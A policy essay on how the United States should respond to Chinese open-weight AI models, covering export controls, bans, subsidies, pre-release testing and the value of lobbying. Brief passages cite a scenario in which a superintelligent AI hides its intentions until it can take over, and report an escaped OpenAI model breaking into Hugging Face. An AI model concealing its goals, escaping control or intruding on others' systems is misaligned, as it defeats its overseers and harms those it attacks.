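At present, American open-weight models are mostly no more capable than those rivals have already released. The strongest American one in early December 2026 was Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December. Raschka gives it a score of 323, against 337 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which had been available for almost four weeks. If the government had blocked Ergo, people who wanted the most capable open model would still have had K3.1 Pro. Ergo may be better at some dangerous task that the score does not measure, but without evidence of that, the benefit of blocking it would have been close to zero.

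The downsides would have remained. American companies that prefer a domestic open model would have had to use an older American model or a Chinese one, and Amazon would have lost its investment. So *d* is probably negative for a model like Ergo.

But if OpenAI or Anthropic decided to publish its best model, a restriction would keep the model from attackers for perhaps four to seven months in the case of hacking. No leading developer seems about to do this, so restricting the most capable models does little harm and, most of the time, little good. It is like insurance against one of a few companies changing its strategy.

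A Chinese release therefore removes the lasting protection a restriction gives against attackers. The restriction still delays them, and it still burdens domestic users and developers.

### Banning the use of Chinese models

The effect of banning Chinese models depends on how many Americans use them. Most figures on this come from OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to models from many developers and counts the tokens used. ARY News' *Chinese open-source AI models capture nearly 30% of global usage* reports that, in a study of 100 trillion tokens by OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the share of Chinese open models rose from 1.2% in late 2024 to a peak of nearly 30% in 2025. By July 2026, Chinese models accounted for about 60% of the tokens American companies used on the platform, according to Bloomberg figures in eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S.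 Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026).

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) notes that OpenRouter's figures cover only the traffic routed through it, so they do not show that American business runs mostly on Chinese AI. They leave out everyone who uses ChatGPT or buys directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. OpenRouter's customers compare models and switch between them, so they are more likely than most to choose a cheap one. The figures also leave out companies that run open models on their own machines or through other hosts. Fireworks, one such host, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, which Cloutier and colleagues put at twice the volume of OpenAI's API in March 2026. These omissions bias the figures in different directions, and the true Chinese share is unknown.

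Token counts are also a poor measure of revenue or importance. Asplund estimates in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* that OpenRouter's income per token fell by about 60% as customers moved to cheaper Chinese models. In Mozilla's survey of developers, open models reached finished products 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. A company may send millions of routine requests to a Chinese model and use Claude for its most valuable work.

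Still, the share is large enough that a ban would raise costs for many American firms and send customers to American developers. Anthropic points out that a ban would not stop attackers. Its opposition is more credible because a ban would have served its commercial interest. According to Mozilla, Washington had debated a ban and decided against it by September.

Anthropic's main worry is that an authoritarian government will build models stronger than America's and use them for military superiority or repression. It points out that the most dangerous model might be one trained in secret for the Chinese army. That danger doesn't depend on whether China publishes its models or American businesses use them, so the company's remedies, chip controls and action against distillation, would be worth debating even if every Chinese model were open.

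### Paying for American open models

Supporters of American open models see the Chinese releases as the reason to have a policy. If China released no open models, an American company that needed one would use an American model because it had no alternative. Because China does release them, American developers have to compete for users. If they lose, other countries' software, training courses and technical standards may be designed around a Chinese model.

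The Chinese releases reduce what a subsidy would achieve, because strong free models already exist and are cheap to run. A long simulated attack cost UK AISI about $85 with either of the two Claude models and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the DeepSeek model got less far. A subsidized American model would have to compete with such low prices.

Dependence on Chinese models is the harder issue. In August 2026, DeepSeek raised the price of its models' output by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6, the first such increase for an open model that Mozilla recorded. Because the models are open, customers can move to another host or run them themselves, whereas customers of a closed model would have had to pay or leave. But American users still depend on Chinese developers for the next model. If China's new export rules ever stopped new releases, users could keep using the last one for a while and then turn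 to the best American alternative, which is about three months behind on Raschka's index.

Three months is a modest loss for most businesses, but it may be a poor guide to the future, because American developers could give up on open models if Chinese ones took all the users. A subsidy for American open models would then be insurance against China stopping its releases, and its value would depend on how likely that is. If China were certain to always publish its best models, this insurance would be worthless, and the subsidy would need another justification, such as distrust of what a Chinese developer might have trained into a model.

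### Testing before and after release

If an American model fails a mandatory test and a Chinese model with the same dangerous ability is about to appear, blocking the American one only delays the danger. Anthropic therefore wants testing to be global. It thinks China might cooperate at least on preventing AI-assisted biological weapons, which threaten China too.

But testing also produces knowledge, which a Chinese release makes more valuable. A hospital or a power company can prepare better if it knows what the newest open model can do. The government can download the weights like anyone else, so it needs no permission from Beijing to test them and can decide how quickly to do so. A former State Department official writes in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek R1 within a week of its release in January 2025, but that the results stayed inside the government for months because Commerce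 Department leaders could not decide what to do with them. CAISI finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 about three weeks after release, and the results for Kimi K3 came out before the weights did. Open models trail closed ones by only a few months, so a months-long delay in publishing test results can use up most of the warning.

Chinese developers may cooperate in this for their own reasons. Zhipu gave selected security partners controlled access to GLM-5.3 during the two weeks it held back the model's weights, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). An American agency could ask for such access to the next model.

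Tests of American and Chinese models can also measure the marginal risk of an American release, and so show whether blocking it would be futile. Anthropic wants to test open models for risk instead of judging them in advance, and would exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities. Tests could also help settle its dispute with the open letter's signers over whether wide access helps defenders.

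### When a certain release reverses the best policy

Both sides in this dispute think American policy matters. Supporters of American open models think the United States has more to lose by restricting them when China releases its own. Anthropic thinks chips, distillation and testing matter as much as they did before the Chinese releases.

A policy that would be good if China held back can be bad if China is certain to release. Suppose that if China held back, a restriction would prevent harm worth 100 and American users and developers would lose 30, so *D* is 70. If China releases, the restriction prevents only 10, by delaying attackers for a few months, and the loss rises to 40 because customers move to Chinese models, so *d* is −30. If the restriction has no influence on China, restricting and not restricting are equally good at a *p* of 0.7. At 0.8, the earlier forecast for models above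 the Chinese thresholds, the restriction is worth 0.8 × (−30) + 0.2 × 70, or −10.

The choice of policy still matters if China releases, because the restriction then has a benefit of 10 and a cost of 40, which makes not restricting better by 30. Someone who looked only at the 10 might call the restriction nearly futile and miss this difference. People who call a restriction futile often mean something like "its costs exceed its small benefit", but that argument needs evidence about costs. If the restriction covered only a few models with exceptional abilities, and so cost 5 instead of 40, *d* would be positive and the restriction would be worthwhile despite the same Chinese release.

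### Encryption in the 1990s

The United States had a long dispute like this over encryption, which scrambles messages so that only someone with the right key can read them. American intelligence agencies wanted to keep reading foreign communications, and for most of the 1990s the government treated strong encryption as a weapon for export purposes. Software companies could freely sell abroad only products with short keys, usually 40 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper has to try, and 40 bits was weak even then. In 1995 a French student broke a 40-bit key in about eight days on borrowed computers.

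Companies answered that foreigners could get strong encryption elsewhere. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, had released a free encryption program called PGP in 1991, and copies soon reached other countries. Researchers began counting foreign products to support the companies' argument. In 1999 Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University published *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products in the Face of U.S. Export Regulations*. They found 805 products from 35 countries, 149 more than a survey had found at the end of 1997. At least 167 of them used strong encryption.

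A count of products is weak evidence that they were substitutes, and four-fifths of those on the list were not known to have strong encryption. *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society*, a 1996 report by a National Research Council committee, had more usefully distinguished separate security programs from encryption built into ordinary software. The separate programs were easy to find abroad, but most people used whatever encryption came with their ordinary software, and American companies dominated that market. A drug trafficker could install PGP, but millions of other people used the weak version of an American browser because it was the one they had.

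So the controls did have effects, despite the foreign products. They probably kept much ordinary traffic readable for some years, though only the agencies know how useful that was. They did little against careful criminals. They also pushed development abroad. Two programmers in Australia, Eric Young and Tim Hudson, wrote a free encryption library called SSLeay, which American rules could not reach, and its successor, OpenSSL, came to protect a large part of the web. In 2015, after the policy had ended, researchers showed that attackers could still trick many websites and browsers into using the old export-grade keys, which by then took only hours to break.

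In January 2000 the government largely lifted its controls on encryption exports. Companies could export retail encryption products of any strength after a single technical review, except to a few embargoed countries, and anyone could publish encryption source code on the internet after notifying the government. The reasons included foreign competition, pressure from Congress and a court ruling that treated source code as protected speech, so the change does not show that the surveys alone were enough.

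Strong encryption is an imperfect comparison for AI because it mainly protects its users. The case for letting it spread was therefore better than the case for spreading a tool that breaks into other people's computers. But the distinction between careful criminals and everyone else also applies to AI. A Chinese model weakens an American restriction most among people willing to look for the model, remove its safeguards and find the hardware to run it.

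### What a foreign availability test would ask about weights

Under the Export Administration Act of 1979, a company could ask the US government to drop a national security export control because of "foreign availability". The company had to show that buyers in the controlled countries could get a product of comparable quality from outside the United States, in large enough quantities to make the control ineffective. If it succeeded, the government had to lift the control unless the president found that doing so would harm national security. In that case, the government was supposed to negotiate with the supplying countries to cut off the supply.

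The government never applied this test to encryption. When President Clinton moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's control in 1996, his order declared that exports could harm national security even where comparable foreign products existed, and that the evidence was too secret for courts to review. The 2018 law that replaced most of the 1979 act keeps the idea behind the test as a statement of policy: controls by one country alone are less effective for items widely available elsewhere.

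Published weights are mostly outside export controls today, but the government has begun to control access to closed models. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to let any foreign person use Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5 (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality as they logged in, so it switched both models off for everyone. If officials extended such a rule to open models, they would have to settle several questions through a foreign availability test.

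A rival could easily meet demand for an open model, because one published file can supply the world. A foreign machine-tool maker, by contrast, might be able to supply only ten machines when buyers wanted a thousand.

Buyers can download Kimi K3, but few have the hardware to run it. The test of whether they can get the model would have to count people who could run it, including on rented machines.

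How a rival's model was made could also matter. If a Chinese company distilled its model from an American one, the foreign supply depends partly on American services, and better checks on those services' users might reduce it. A government could reasonably keep a control in place despite a rival's release if its own lax oversight had made that release possible. But better checks would affect only future models.

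Comparable quality would be the hardest to judge, and general scores would be misleading. At the end of July 2026, a lawyer for an American developer could have cited Kimi K3 as proof that foreign models were only about three months behind. An official worried about serious attacks could have replied that Kimi K3 had taken full control of its target in none of 41 cases. The official would have had the better argument then. But AISI's results suggest that by November, five months after the Commerce Department's letter, anybody could download a model about as good as Mythos 5 at attacking AISI's new test networks. Officials would have to date each finding about foreign availability, specify which ability it covers, and revise it often.

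This suggests that a temporary restriction would be better than a permanent one. The government could hold back an American model with a particular dangerous ability until a foreign open model matched that ability, then let the restriction lapse. In the example above, the restriction would still prevent harm worth 10 by delaying attackers, but it would harm American users and developers only for those few months, which might reduce that harm from 40 to, say, 6. *d* would then rise from −30 to 4. If China held back after all, the restriction would stay in place and still be worth 70. At a *p* of 0.8, the temporary restriction is worth 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 70, or about 17, compared with −10 for the permanent one.

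A rule that permits a release when a foreign model is just as dangerous would need to guard against officials wrongly finding a match, because a release can't be reversed. The developer asking for permission should therefore have to prove that the two models match on the dangerous ability itself, using tests that CAISI or a similar body has run on both.

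## Judging whether advocacy can change national policy

A policy can matter a great deal even if campaigning for it is pointless, because the government may adopt or reject it whatever campaigners do. To judge whether advocacy is futile, an advocate has to estimate a campaign's effect, *c*, which is the amount by which the campaign raises the probability that the government does what the campaigners want.

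Suppose a government considering a ban has an 85% chance of dropping it if nobody objects and a 90% chance if a campaign opposes it, so *c* is 5 percentage points. If the government drops the ban, the campaign's members will feel that they won. But in about 85 of every 90 such cases, the government would have dropped it anyway, so the chance that the campaign made the difference is only about 6%. Failure is equally poor evidence that a campaign had no effect. A campaign that raises the chance of a difficult reform from 1% to 11% has achieved a lot, even though it will still fail about nine times in ten.

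People who write about campaigns usually start from the outcome. The political scientist Matt Grossmann combined 268 histories of American domestic policy since 1945, covering 790 significant changes, and found that historians credited interest groups with a role in about half, though this figure reflects only what the historians believed. Lobbying can look more effective than it is, because lobbyists prefer issues they expect to win and have clients who want to hear that their money was well spent. Observers can also underestimate advocacy, because when both sides campaign hard their efforts can cancel out and neither seems to have had any effect.

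### The American dispute of July 2026

On 20 July 2026, four days after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported signs that the administration could ban the most advanced Chinese models. Officials had considered similar steps in 2025, when the Commerce Department discussed adding several Chinese laboratories to its Entity List, a trade blacklist. That would effectively have cut off American access to their models without a license. The department also circulated draft rules based on its powers over supply chains, and the White House considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for any breach. Officials who worried about stifling innovation blocked all these ideas. By July 2026 some of those officials had left, including the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan,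 and national security hawks had become more vocal.

By the evening of 21 July, officials had distanced themselves from the report of a ban, according to SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026). On 23 July David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, wrote on X that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was right and that "the Kimi Panic needs to stop".

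Narrower measures were still possible. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 21 July the government could sanction Chinese companies that stole from American ones. Later that week the White House accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable model, and Bessent said sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table". Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) describes this as an attempt to punish theft without restricting open models in general.

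On 24 July NVIDIA, Microsoft and other technology companies published the open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. They warned against premature restrictions and asked the government to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power and to invest in shared datasets and testing tools. A few dozen companies signed at first. The programmer Simon Willison counted 235 signatories on 2 August, in *Open letters about AI development* (2026), and the total passed 270 the next day. Anthropic did not sign, although it also opposed a ban.

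### Whether the letter stopped a ban

Officials backed away from a wholesale ban on 21 July, three days before the letter came out, so the letter can't be the reason. At most, it helped to prevent the sanctions and blacklisting that officials were still threatening. Those threats looked serious on the morning of 24 July, when Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that the administration "seems certain" to put some Chinese companies on the Entity List. But it had taken no such action by 15 October, according to Zhou (2026) in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*.

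The best evidence that the industry's advocacy worked comes from New York Times reporting, which The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* summarizes. Bessent, Lutnick and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, spent weeks debating how far to intervene. The options included sanctions, a blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with Chinese developers of open models. Executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta argued against these measures in private messages, phone calls and video conferences. After the outcry, officials turned to making American models more competitive. The Times report draws on more than half a dozen current and former government and industry officials, so it is much better evidence than the letter's signatures, but some of them may have wanted to believe that the lobbying worked.

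The campaign also began before the letter. Semafor's *US tech firms debate curbs on Chinese AI* (2026) reported on 23 July that American start-ups had urged the White House not to restrict Chinese models. Nearly 200 start-ups signed that appeal, according to Granados Hernández and Hoerr's article for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA). The timing is therefore evidence against the open letter having caused the retreat on 21 July, but not against private lobbying, which may have started earlier.

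Diplomacy is a strong alternative to lobbying as an explanation for why DeepSeek hasn't been blacklisted. The Next Web's *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* reports that a government committee had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List in 2025, but the administration held off because it was wary of escalation. Officials were therefore avoiding this step well before anyone wrote an open letter. In the summer, people in the industry expected no hard measures before Xi's visit in September. The lack of a blacklisting between that visit and mid-October fits diplomacy about as well as it fits successful lobbying, because Trump and Xi were due to meet again in November.

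By October, another possible reason was that Anthropic had introduced new defenses against distillation. The company said they cut by 90% to 99% the amount of its models' reasoning that outsiders could extract. Zhou reports that Sacks thought such defenses could reduce the need for the government to step in.

The estimated effect of a campaign depends on which actions are counted as part of it. Suppose, for illustration, that in mid-July the chance of a broad restriction by mid-October was 25% with no industry opposition and 10% with the full campaign. The whole campaign then lowered the chance by 15 points. If the private calls and the start-ups' appeal had already reduced it to 12% before 24 July, the open letter accounted for only the remaining 2 points. The letter's 235th signature contributed almost nothing, since officials already knew the industry's position.

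Dated internal documents could show more clearly whether the campaign or diplomacy influenced officials. A draft blacklisting order withdrawn the day after a call from Nvidia's chief executive would be good evidence that the campaign did, while a memo postponing the order until after a summit would be good evidence that diplomacy did. No such draft or memo has become public.

The same problem arises in assigning credit for the government's interest in American open models. Lutnick met several laboratories around the time of the letter to discuss how American open models could catch up with Chinese ones. In *AI #179 Part 2* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that the letter and these meetings did much to cause each other. He thinks both were responses to the success of Chinese models, which left Washington to offer a better American model, block the Chinese ones or do both. The dates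 support him, since National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told reporters on 14 July, two days before Kimi K3 appeared, that the president's plans required "securing and bolstering our open-source ecosystem". Semafor's *White House not ruling out action on open-source AI models* (2026) adds that the start-up Reflection AI had recently pitched the administration a policy framework for open models.

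### What the government did after the letter

Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that in early August the White House completed a voluntary system for testing powerful models before release. The system covers only closed models and explicitly does not restrict open models once developers have released them. Policy on Chinese open models was still unresolved, according to the article. A lobbyist told Axios that the testing system was never the right tool for Chinese models and that the government was still negotiating limits on their use separately.

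Those limits advanced mainly in Congress. On 29 July Senator Tom Cotton wrote to Lutnick to express concern about American companies' growing reliance on Chinese models. On 1 October two members of the House introduced the China FIREWALL Act, which would forbid federal agencies to use or buy AI models from "foreign entities of concern", or software built on those models. The Senate's annual defense bill contained a similar rule for the Department of Defense. That rule named ten Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, and also covered models derived from theirs by fine-tuning or distillation. Neither bill was law by mid-October. Zhou expects such rules to lead some private companies to avoid Chinese models as well, because a firm that sells to the government would have to keep those models out of its products.

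A campaigner should therefore estimate *c* separately for each policy. The companies that signed the letter may have done a lot to prevent a commercial ban but very little to prevent a ban on government purchases, which affects fewer of them and is much harder to oppose in public.

### How often lobbying changes policy

The most thorough study of lobbying in Washington is *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), by Frank Baumgartner and four other political scientists. They randomly sampled 98 issues that lobbyists were working on between 1999 and 2002, interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials, and tracked each policy. Policy was unchanged on about 70% of the issues after two years and about 60% after four. When policy did change, the change was usually large.

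The side with more lobbying money or campaign contributions won only about half the time, while the side with more allies among senior officials won nearly 80% of the time. Money may still matter. Baumgartner and his colleagues argue that existing policy already reflects past differences in power, so rich groups start with much of what they want and mostly have to defend it. Officials may also join a side because it is winning, so the 80% figure doesn't prove that gaining their support causes success.

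These findings fit the dispute of 2026 well. A ban on Chinese models would have changed existing policy, so its opponents had the easier task. The same proposals failed in 2025 and came back when the officials who had blocked them left. Who works in the White House is probably a better predictor of a ban than how many companies sign a letter.

Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014) collected 1,779 survey questions about policy changes proposed from 1981 to 2002 and checked whether each change happened within four years. The government adopted only about 45% of the changes that four-fifths of affluent Americans favored, but it still adopted about 18% of those that only one-fifth of them favored.

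Neither study measures what an additional campaign would achieve. The economist Karam Kang tried to do that for energy-sector lobbying in 2007 and 2008, using a model in which companies choose how much to spend to influence whether Congress enacts each proposal. In a 2016 paper, she estimated that spending had a real but very small effect on the probability of enactment. The lobbying was still profitable, with average returns above 130%, because the policies were worth so much to the companies.

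Experiments can isolate the effect of lobbying because researchers choose at random who gets lobbied. Daniel Bergan and Richard Cole (2015) randomly chose which Michigan legislators would get calls from constituents about an anti-bullying bill. The calls made legislators about 12 percentage points more likely to support it. That is a large effect, but many legislators have no firm view on such a bill, and nobody is paying lobbyists to defeat it. The experiment also measured individual votes, and shifting votes changes the law only when the result is close.

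When an outside group enters a dispute where large companies already oppose it, a reasonable starting guess for *c* would be one percentage point or less. A guess of ten points would need specific evidence, such as an undecided official who has asked for the group's advice.

### Alexander's case for waiting

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, argued in August 2026 that people worried about AI risk should not campaign against open weights for now. He expects that they would lose to a strong coalition and waste their goodwill. He also thinks the campaign is unnecessary, because governments are reluctant to prepare for disasters but react strongly after one, as they did after the September 11 attacks and Covid. He therefore expects a first small disaster, or "foreshock", to bring restrictions without much effort from campaigners.

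Alexander concludes that people should spend political effort in advance only on dangers for which the first warning would come too late. His main example is a takeover by a superintelligent AI, which would hide its intentions until it was sure of winning. But he does not think this danger justifies a campaign against open weights, because closed models are about six months ahead and the problem would appear in them first. If developers had learned to control the closed models by then, they would have those months to prepare before open models caught up.

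He thinks criminal hacking would give plenty of warning, because it would cause billions of dollars in damage and governments would act long before the internet became unusable. Biological attacks are more frightening, but he notes that most people who attempt them are bad at it. Among the attacks by non-state groups that Wikipedia lists, the median death toll is zero. AI would make such attacks twice as effective before it made them a thousand times as effective, and he expects two deaths from an AI-assisted anthrax mailing to be enough to make the government panic and ban everything.

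The strongest counterargument, which Alexander raises himself, is that biological attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that nobody may attempt one between the time AI makes them twice as effective and the time it makes them a thousand times as effective. The first AI-assisted attack would then be a catastrophe. Alexander acknowledges that this could happen, but he thinks AI will also make attempts more frequent, and that hacking alone would alarm people enough to change policy.

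This risk depends on how fast progress is and how often attacks occur. Going from twice to a thousand times as effective takes about nine doublings, which take 9 months at one month each and 27 months at three months each. If noticed attacks occur at random at a constant yearly rate *a*, the chance of none in *T* years is e^(−*aT*).

| Noticed attacks per year | No warning in 9 months | No warning in 27 months |
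|---|---|---|
| One every two years | 69% | 32% |
| Two a year | 22% | 1% |

Alexander's reply about frequency moves the estimate from the upper row to the lower one, which makes the chance of no warning much lower if progress is slow. If progress is fast, that chance is still about one in five, and an attack serves as a warning only if it can be recognized as AI-assisted. If the government then needed six months to act, only attacks in the first three months of the 9-month period would come early enough. Even at two attacks a year, the chance of no useful warning would be about 61%.

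Hacking could still alarm governments into acting, as Alexander says. But a government that has just suffered a wave of hacking might restrict hacking tools and do nothing about biological risks.

His argument works better for closed models than for open ones, because a government can order a company to switch off a service. If an open model causes the foreshock, an American ban can stop only later American releases, so the panic would have to spread to the Chinese government too.

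### Whether the reaction would come in time

Mowshowitz, writing shortly after the open letter, agrees that smaller disasters would probably come first and give people a chance to react. But he expects no serious reaction until something catastrophic happens or people really get hurt, and he cites the weak response when an escaped OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face. He also thinks reacting late would leave people less free than restricting the release of dangerous models early, because once those models are widely available, a government that wants to keep control would have to monitor how people use them, which means some mass surveillance even in the best case.

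The Hugging Face incident, which Alexander cites in support of his theory, also raises a problem for it. The incident was a warning about a closed model, but supporters of open weights cited it in their favor because the victim needed a Chinese open model to investigate. A foreshock may therefore strengthen the coalition he expects it to defeat.

Some American disasters have led to new laws, while others have not. In 1937 a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people, and the next year Congress required manufacturers to show that new drugs were safe before selling them. This supports Alexander's case for waiting, but reformers had introduced a drug bill in 1933 and argued for it for years, so Congress had a proposal to work from. After a gunman murdered 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in 2012, a proposal to extend background checks on gun buyers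 failed in the Senate with 54 of the 60 votes it needed. A well-organized coalition can keep its influence after a disaster, and Alexander argues for waiting because the coalition behind open weights is very well organized.

The drug law suggests an option between a full campaign and doing nothing. Campaigners can draft a bill, find a few officials who understand it and wait. Mowshowitz endorses something similar for AI policy, a plan written in advance for when a crisis begins, like the pandemic plan officials might have wished they had in February 2020. This would use little of the goodwill that Alexander wants to save. Mowshowitz also accepts supporting policies that are good for other reasons and happen to hurt open weights, as long as supporters admit the damage.

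### Whether defeatism makes itself true

Critics often say that arguments like Alexander's lower the chance of success by persuading people not to try. Suppose a law requiring safety tests has a 2% chance of passing if three organizations campaign for it and a 15% chance if thirty do. If all thirty hear that the cause is hopeless, most will stay away, the law will fail, and the forecast will look correct. People's expectations help decide the outcome, as they do in the stag hunt between America and China.

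The charge is fair against someone who looks at a weak campaign and concludes that a larger one would also fail. It is weaker against Alexander, who predicts failure even if his side uses all its political capital. To answer him, critics need evidence that a joint effort would have a real chance of success. If the chance were only 3%, encouraging thirty organizations to join would waste most of their work, and their members might be less willing to help next time.

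Alexander's forecast may still be too confident, given how quickly the outlook changed that summer. On the day the open letter came out, Uren wrote that he expected the era of powerful, freely downloadable models to end because both governments were turning against them. Two weeks later, the White House had left open models out of its testing system. An estimate of a campaign's chances made on 20 July would have been very different from one made in August, although the models and their dangers were almost the same.

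## Calculating the expected value of advocacy

A campaign is worth its effect on the probability of a policy, multiplied by the value of that policy, minus the cost of campaigning. If *c* is the effect and *k* the cost, the formula for the value of a restriction becomes a formula for advocating one:

**value of advocacy = *c* × (*p*·*d* + (1 − *p*)·*D* + *i*·*G*) − *k***

The calculation counts against a campaign both the money it spends and the political goodwill it uses up, which Alexander wants campaigners to save. The amounts below are illustrative and in units of $1 billion of gain or loss to society. Because they include everyone's gains and losses, a campaign can be worthwhile even if the people who pay for it get almost none of the return.

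### A base case

Someone who fears a dangerous class of open model might value the outcome at −100 if America allows releases, whatever China does. If America restricts them, they might value it at 0 if China holds back and −95 if China releases anyway, because the delay prevents a little of the harm. *D* is then 100, *d* is 5 and *G* is 95.

With *p* at 0.9 and *i* at 0.02, the restriction is worth 16.4: 4.5 from the delay, 10 from the chance that China holds back and 1.9 from influence. If the restriction instead makes Chinese developers more eager to release their models, so that *i* is −0.05, it is worth 9.75. Even if it made China's release certain, it would be worth 5 from the delay alone.

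### When the restriction costs America its position

The base case leaves out what America loses if a restriction drives customers to Chinese models. Suppose that if China releases, this loss outweighs the benefit of the delay by 30. Restricting while China releases then gives −130 instead of −95, so *d* is −30 and *G* is 130. With the same *p* and *i*, the restriction is worth −27 + 10 + 2.6, or −14.4. It now does more harm than good, even though the person fears open models as much as before. With *i* at zero, the restriction is worth having only if *p* is below 100/130, or about 0.77.

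Commey offers a way to estimate the loss from withholding a model when a hostile state already has an adequate substitute. The yearly loss is the benefits users forgo, plus the harm defenders could have prevented with the model, minus the misuse that withholding it avoids. Dividing the yearly loss by a discount rate gives a total, which is then reduced by any one-time loss that an irreversible release would have caused. If the yearly amounts are 9, 7 and 2, and the discount rate is Commey's illustrative 35%, the total is (9 + 7 − 2)/0.35 = 40. A one-time loss of 10 reduces it to 30.

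The 7 for defenders could be too high. If the substitute is a public Chinese release, defenders can download it too, and they lose only what they cannot or will not do with a Chinese model. If they lose nothing, *d* is −10 instead of −30 and the restriction is worth 3.2. So whether the restriction is a good idea could depend on whether American hospitals and power companies are willing to run Chinese models. With a discount rate of 10% instead of 35%, the original yearly amounts would give a loss of 130, but only if the benefits continued almost indefinitely, which is implausible for a model that better ones will soon replace.

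### The same calculation for an advocate of openness

Someone who thinks open models do more good than harm could reverse the signs of the base case. For them, allowing American releases is worth 100 whatever China does. Restricting them is worth 0 if China holds back and 95 if it releases, because most people can use the Chinese model instead. *D* is then −100, *d* is −5 and *G* is −95, and the restriction is worth −16.4. Preventing it is worth as much to this person as achieving it was to someone who feared open models. The futility objection also applies equally to both, since defeating the restriction would save only 5 if China were certain to release.

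Opponents of restriction often warn that it would spur Chinese developers to publish more. For this person, that response would make the restriction less harmful, because they value an extra Chinese open model as a benefit. An *i* of −0.05 reduces the restriction's harm to 9.75.

Lost position strengthens the case for openness. Suppose it again lowers the value of restricting while China releases by 35. For someone who favors open models, that outcome falls from 95 to 60, and the restriction is worth −47.2 at a *p* of 0.9. Two people with opposite views of open models could therefore both oppose the restriction at that *p*. At 0.5 they would disagree sharply, since the restriction would be worth −71.2 to the person who favors open models and 37.6 to the other.

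### What a $1 million campaign returns

Suppose a campaign costs $1 million and raises the chance of the restriction by 0.0001, or one in 10,000. In the base case it returns 0.0001 × $16.4 billion = $1.64 million, a net gain of $640,000.

If *d* and *i* are both zero, the whole return comes from uncertainty about China. The campaign then breaks even when *p* is 0.9 and returns only $0.1 million when *p* is 0.99, so uncertainty alone may not justify the cost.

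Evidence from other lobbying gives very different figures for *c*. Kang (2015) found that energy lobbying changed the average policy's chance of becoming law by only 0.05 percentage points. A single unopposed group would have had to spend at least $3 million to change a policy's chance by 1.2 points. That is up to 0.4 points per million dollars, or 40 times the figure assumed here, but opposing lobbies partly cancel each other out.

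The Waxman–Markey bill, a 2009 proposal to cap American greenhouse gas emissions, shows how large the combined effect of lobbying can be. According to emLab, a research group at the University of California, Santa Barbara, lobbying lowered the bill's chances by 13 percentage points, at an expected cost to society of $60 billion. Under the formula, these figures imply that the bill was worth about $460 billion. Firms that expected to lose from the bill lobbied more effectively than those that expected to gain, and additional spending had diminishing returns. If open models are similar, a campaign for restriction would achieve less than an equally expensive campaign against it.

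The formula also assumes that *c* is the same whether or not China releases. It may not be, because an accident that frightened both governments would make an American restriction easier to win and a Chinese release less likely. Suppose *c* is 0.0004 if China holds back and 0.000067 if it releases, which still averages 0.0001 when weighted by the probability of each. With *i* at zero, the base-case campaign would return $4.3 million instead of $1.45 million. Campaigners who can choose when to act should therefore prefer a time when China also has doubts about releasing.

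### Which input matters most

The table changes one input of the base case at a time. The ranges are guesses, but each is wide enough to include values that informed people might defend.

| Input | Range | Value of the restriction |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | 0.99 to 0.8 | 7.85 to 25.9 |
| *i* | −0.05 to 0.04 | 9.75 to 18.3 |
| *D* | 50 to 200 | 11.4 to 26.4 |
| *d* | −30 to 20 | −14.4 to 29.6 |

Only *d*, the effect of a restriction when China releases, changes the sign of the result. It also counts about nine times as much as *D* per unit, because China releases in nine cases out of ten. People who argue about American restrictions spend much of their time on *p*, but they would often learn more about which side to take by estimating *d*.

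Whether to campaign at all depends more on *c*, which is harder to estimate than anything in the table. In the base case, the $1 million would return $164,000 if *c* is 0.00001 and $16.4 million if *c* is 0.001.

Commey reached a similar result with a more detailed model. He compared four release policies across 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs. The benefits of wider access and the risks of controlled access affected the ranking at least as much as how fast attackers found substitutes. The results also depended heavily on the input ranges he chose. Controlled access was the best policy in 7.7% of combinations when the ranges were narrow and in 32.3% when they were wide. Such percentages reflect an author's assumptions and are not probabilities that a policy is right.

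### What information would be worth buying

Information is worth paying for if it might change a decision. *Information Value Theory* (1966), by the engineer Ronald Howard, shows how to price it by comparing the expected result of deciding after learning the answer with that of deciding now.

In the base case, even a perfect forecast of China's conduct would be worth nothing to the American government, because restricting is better whether China releases or not. In the lost-position case, with *p* at 0.9 and *i* at zero, the forecast would be worth $10 billion. The government would not restrict without it, but there is a 10% chance that the forecast would show that China will hold back, and restricting would then gain $100 billion.

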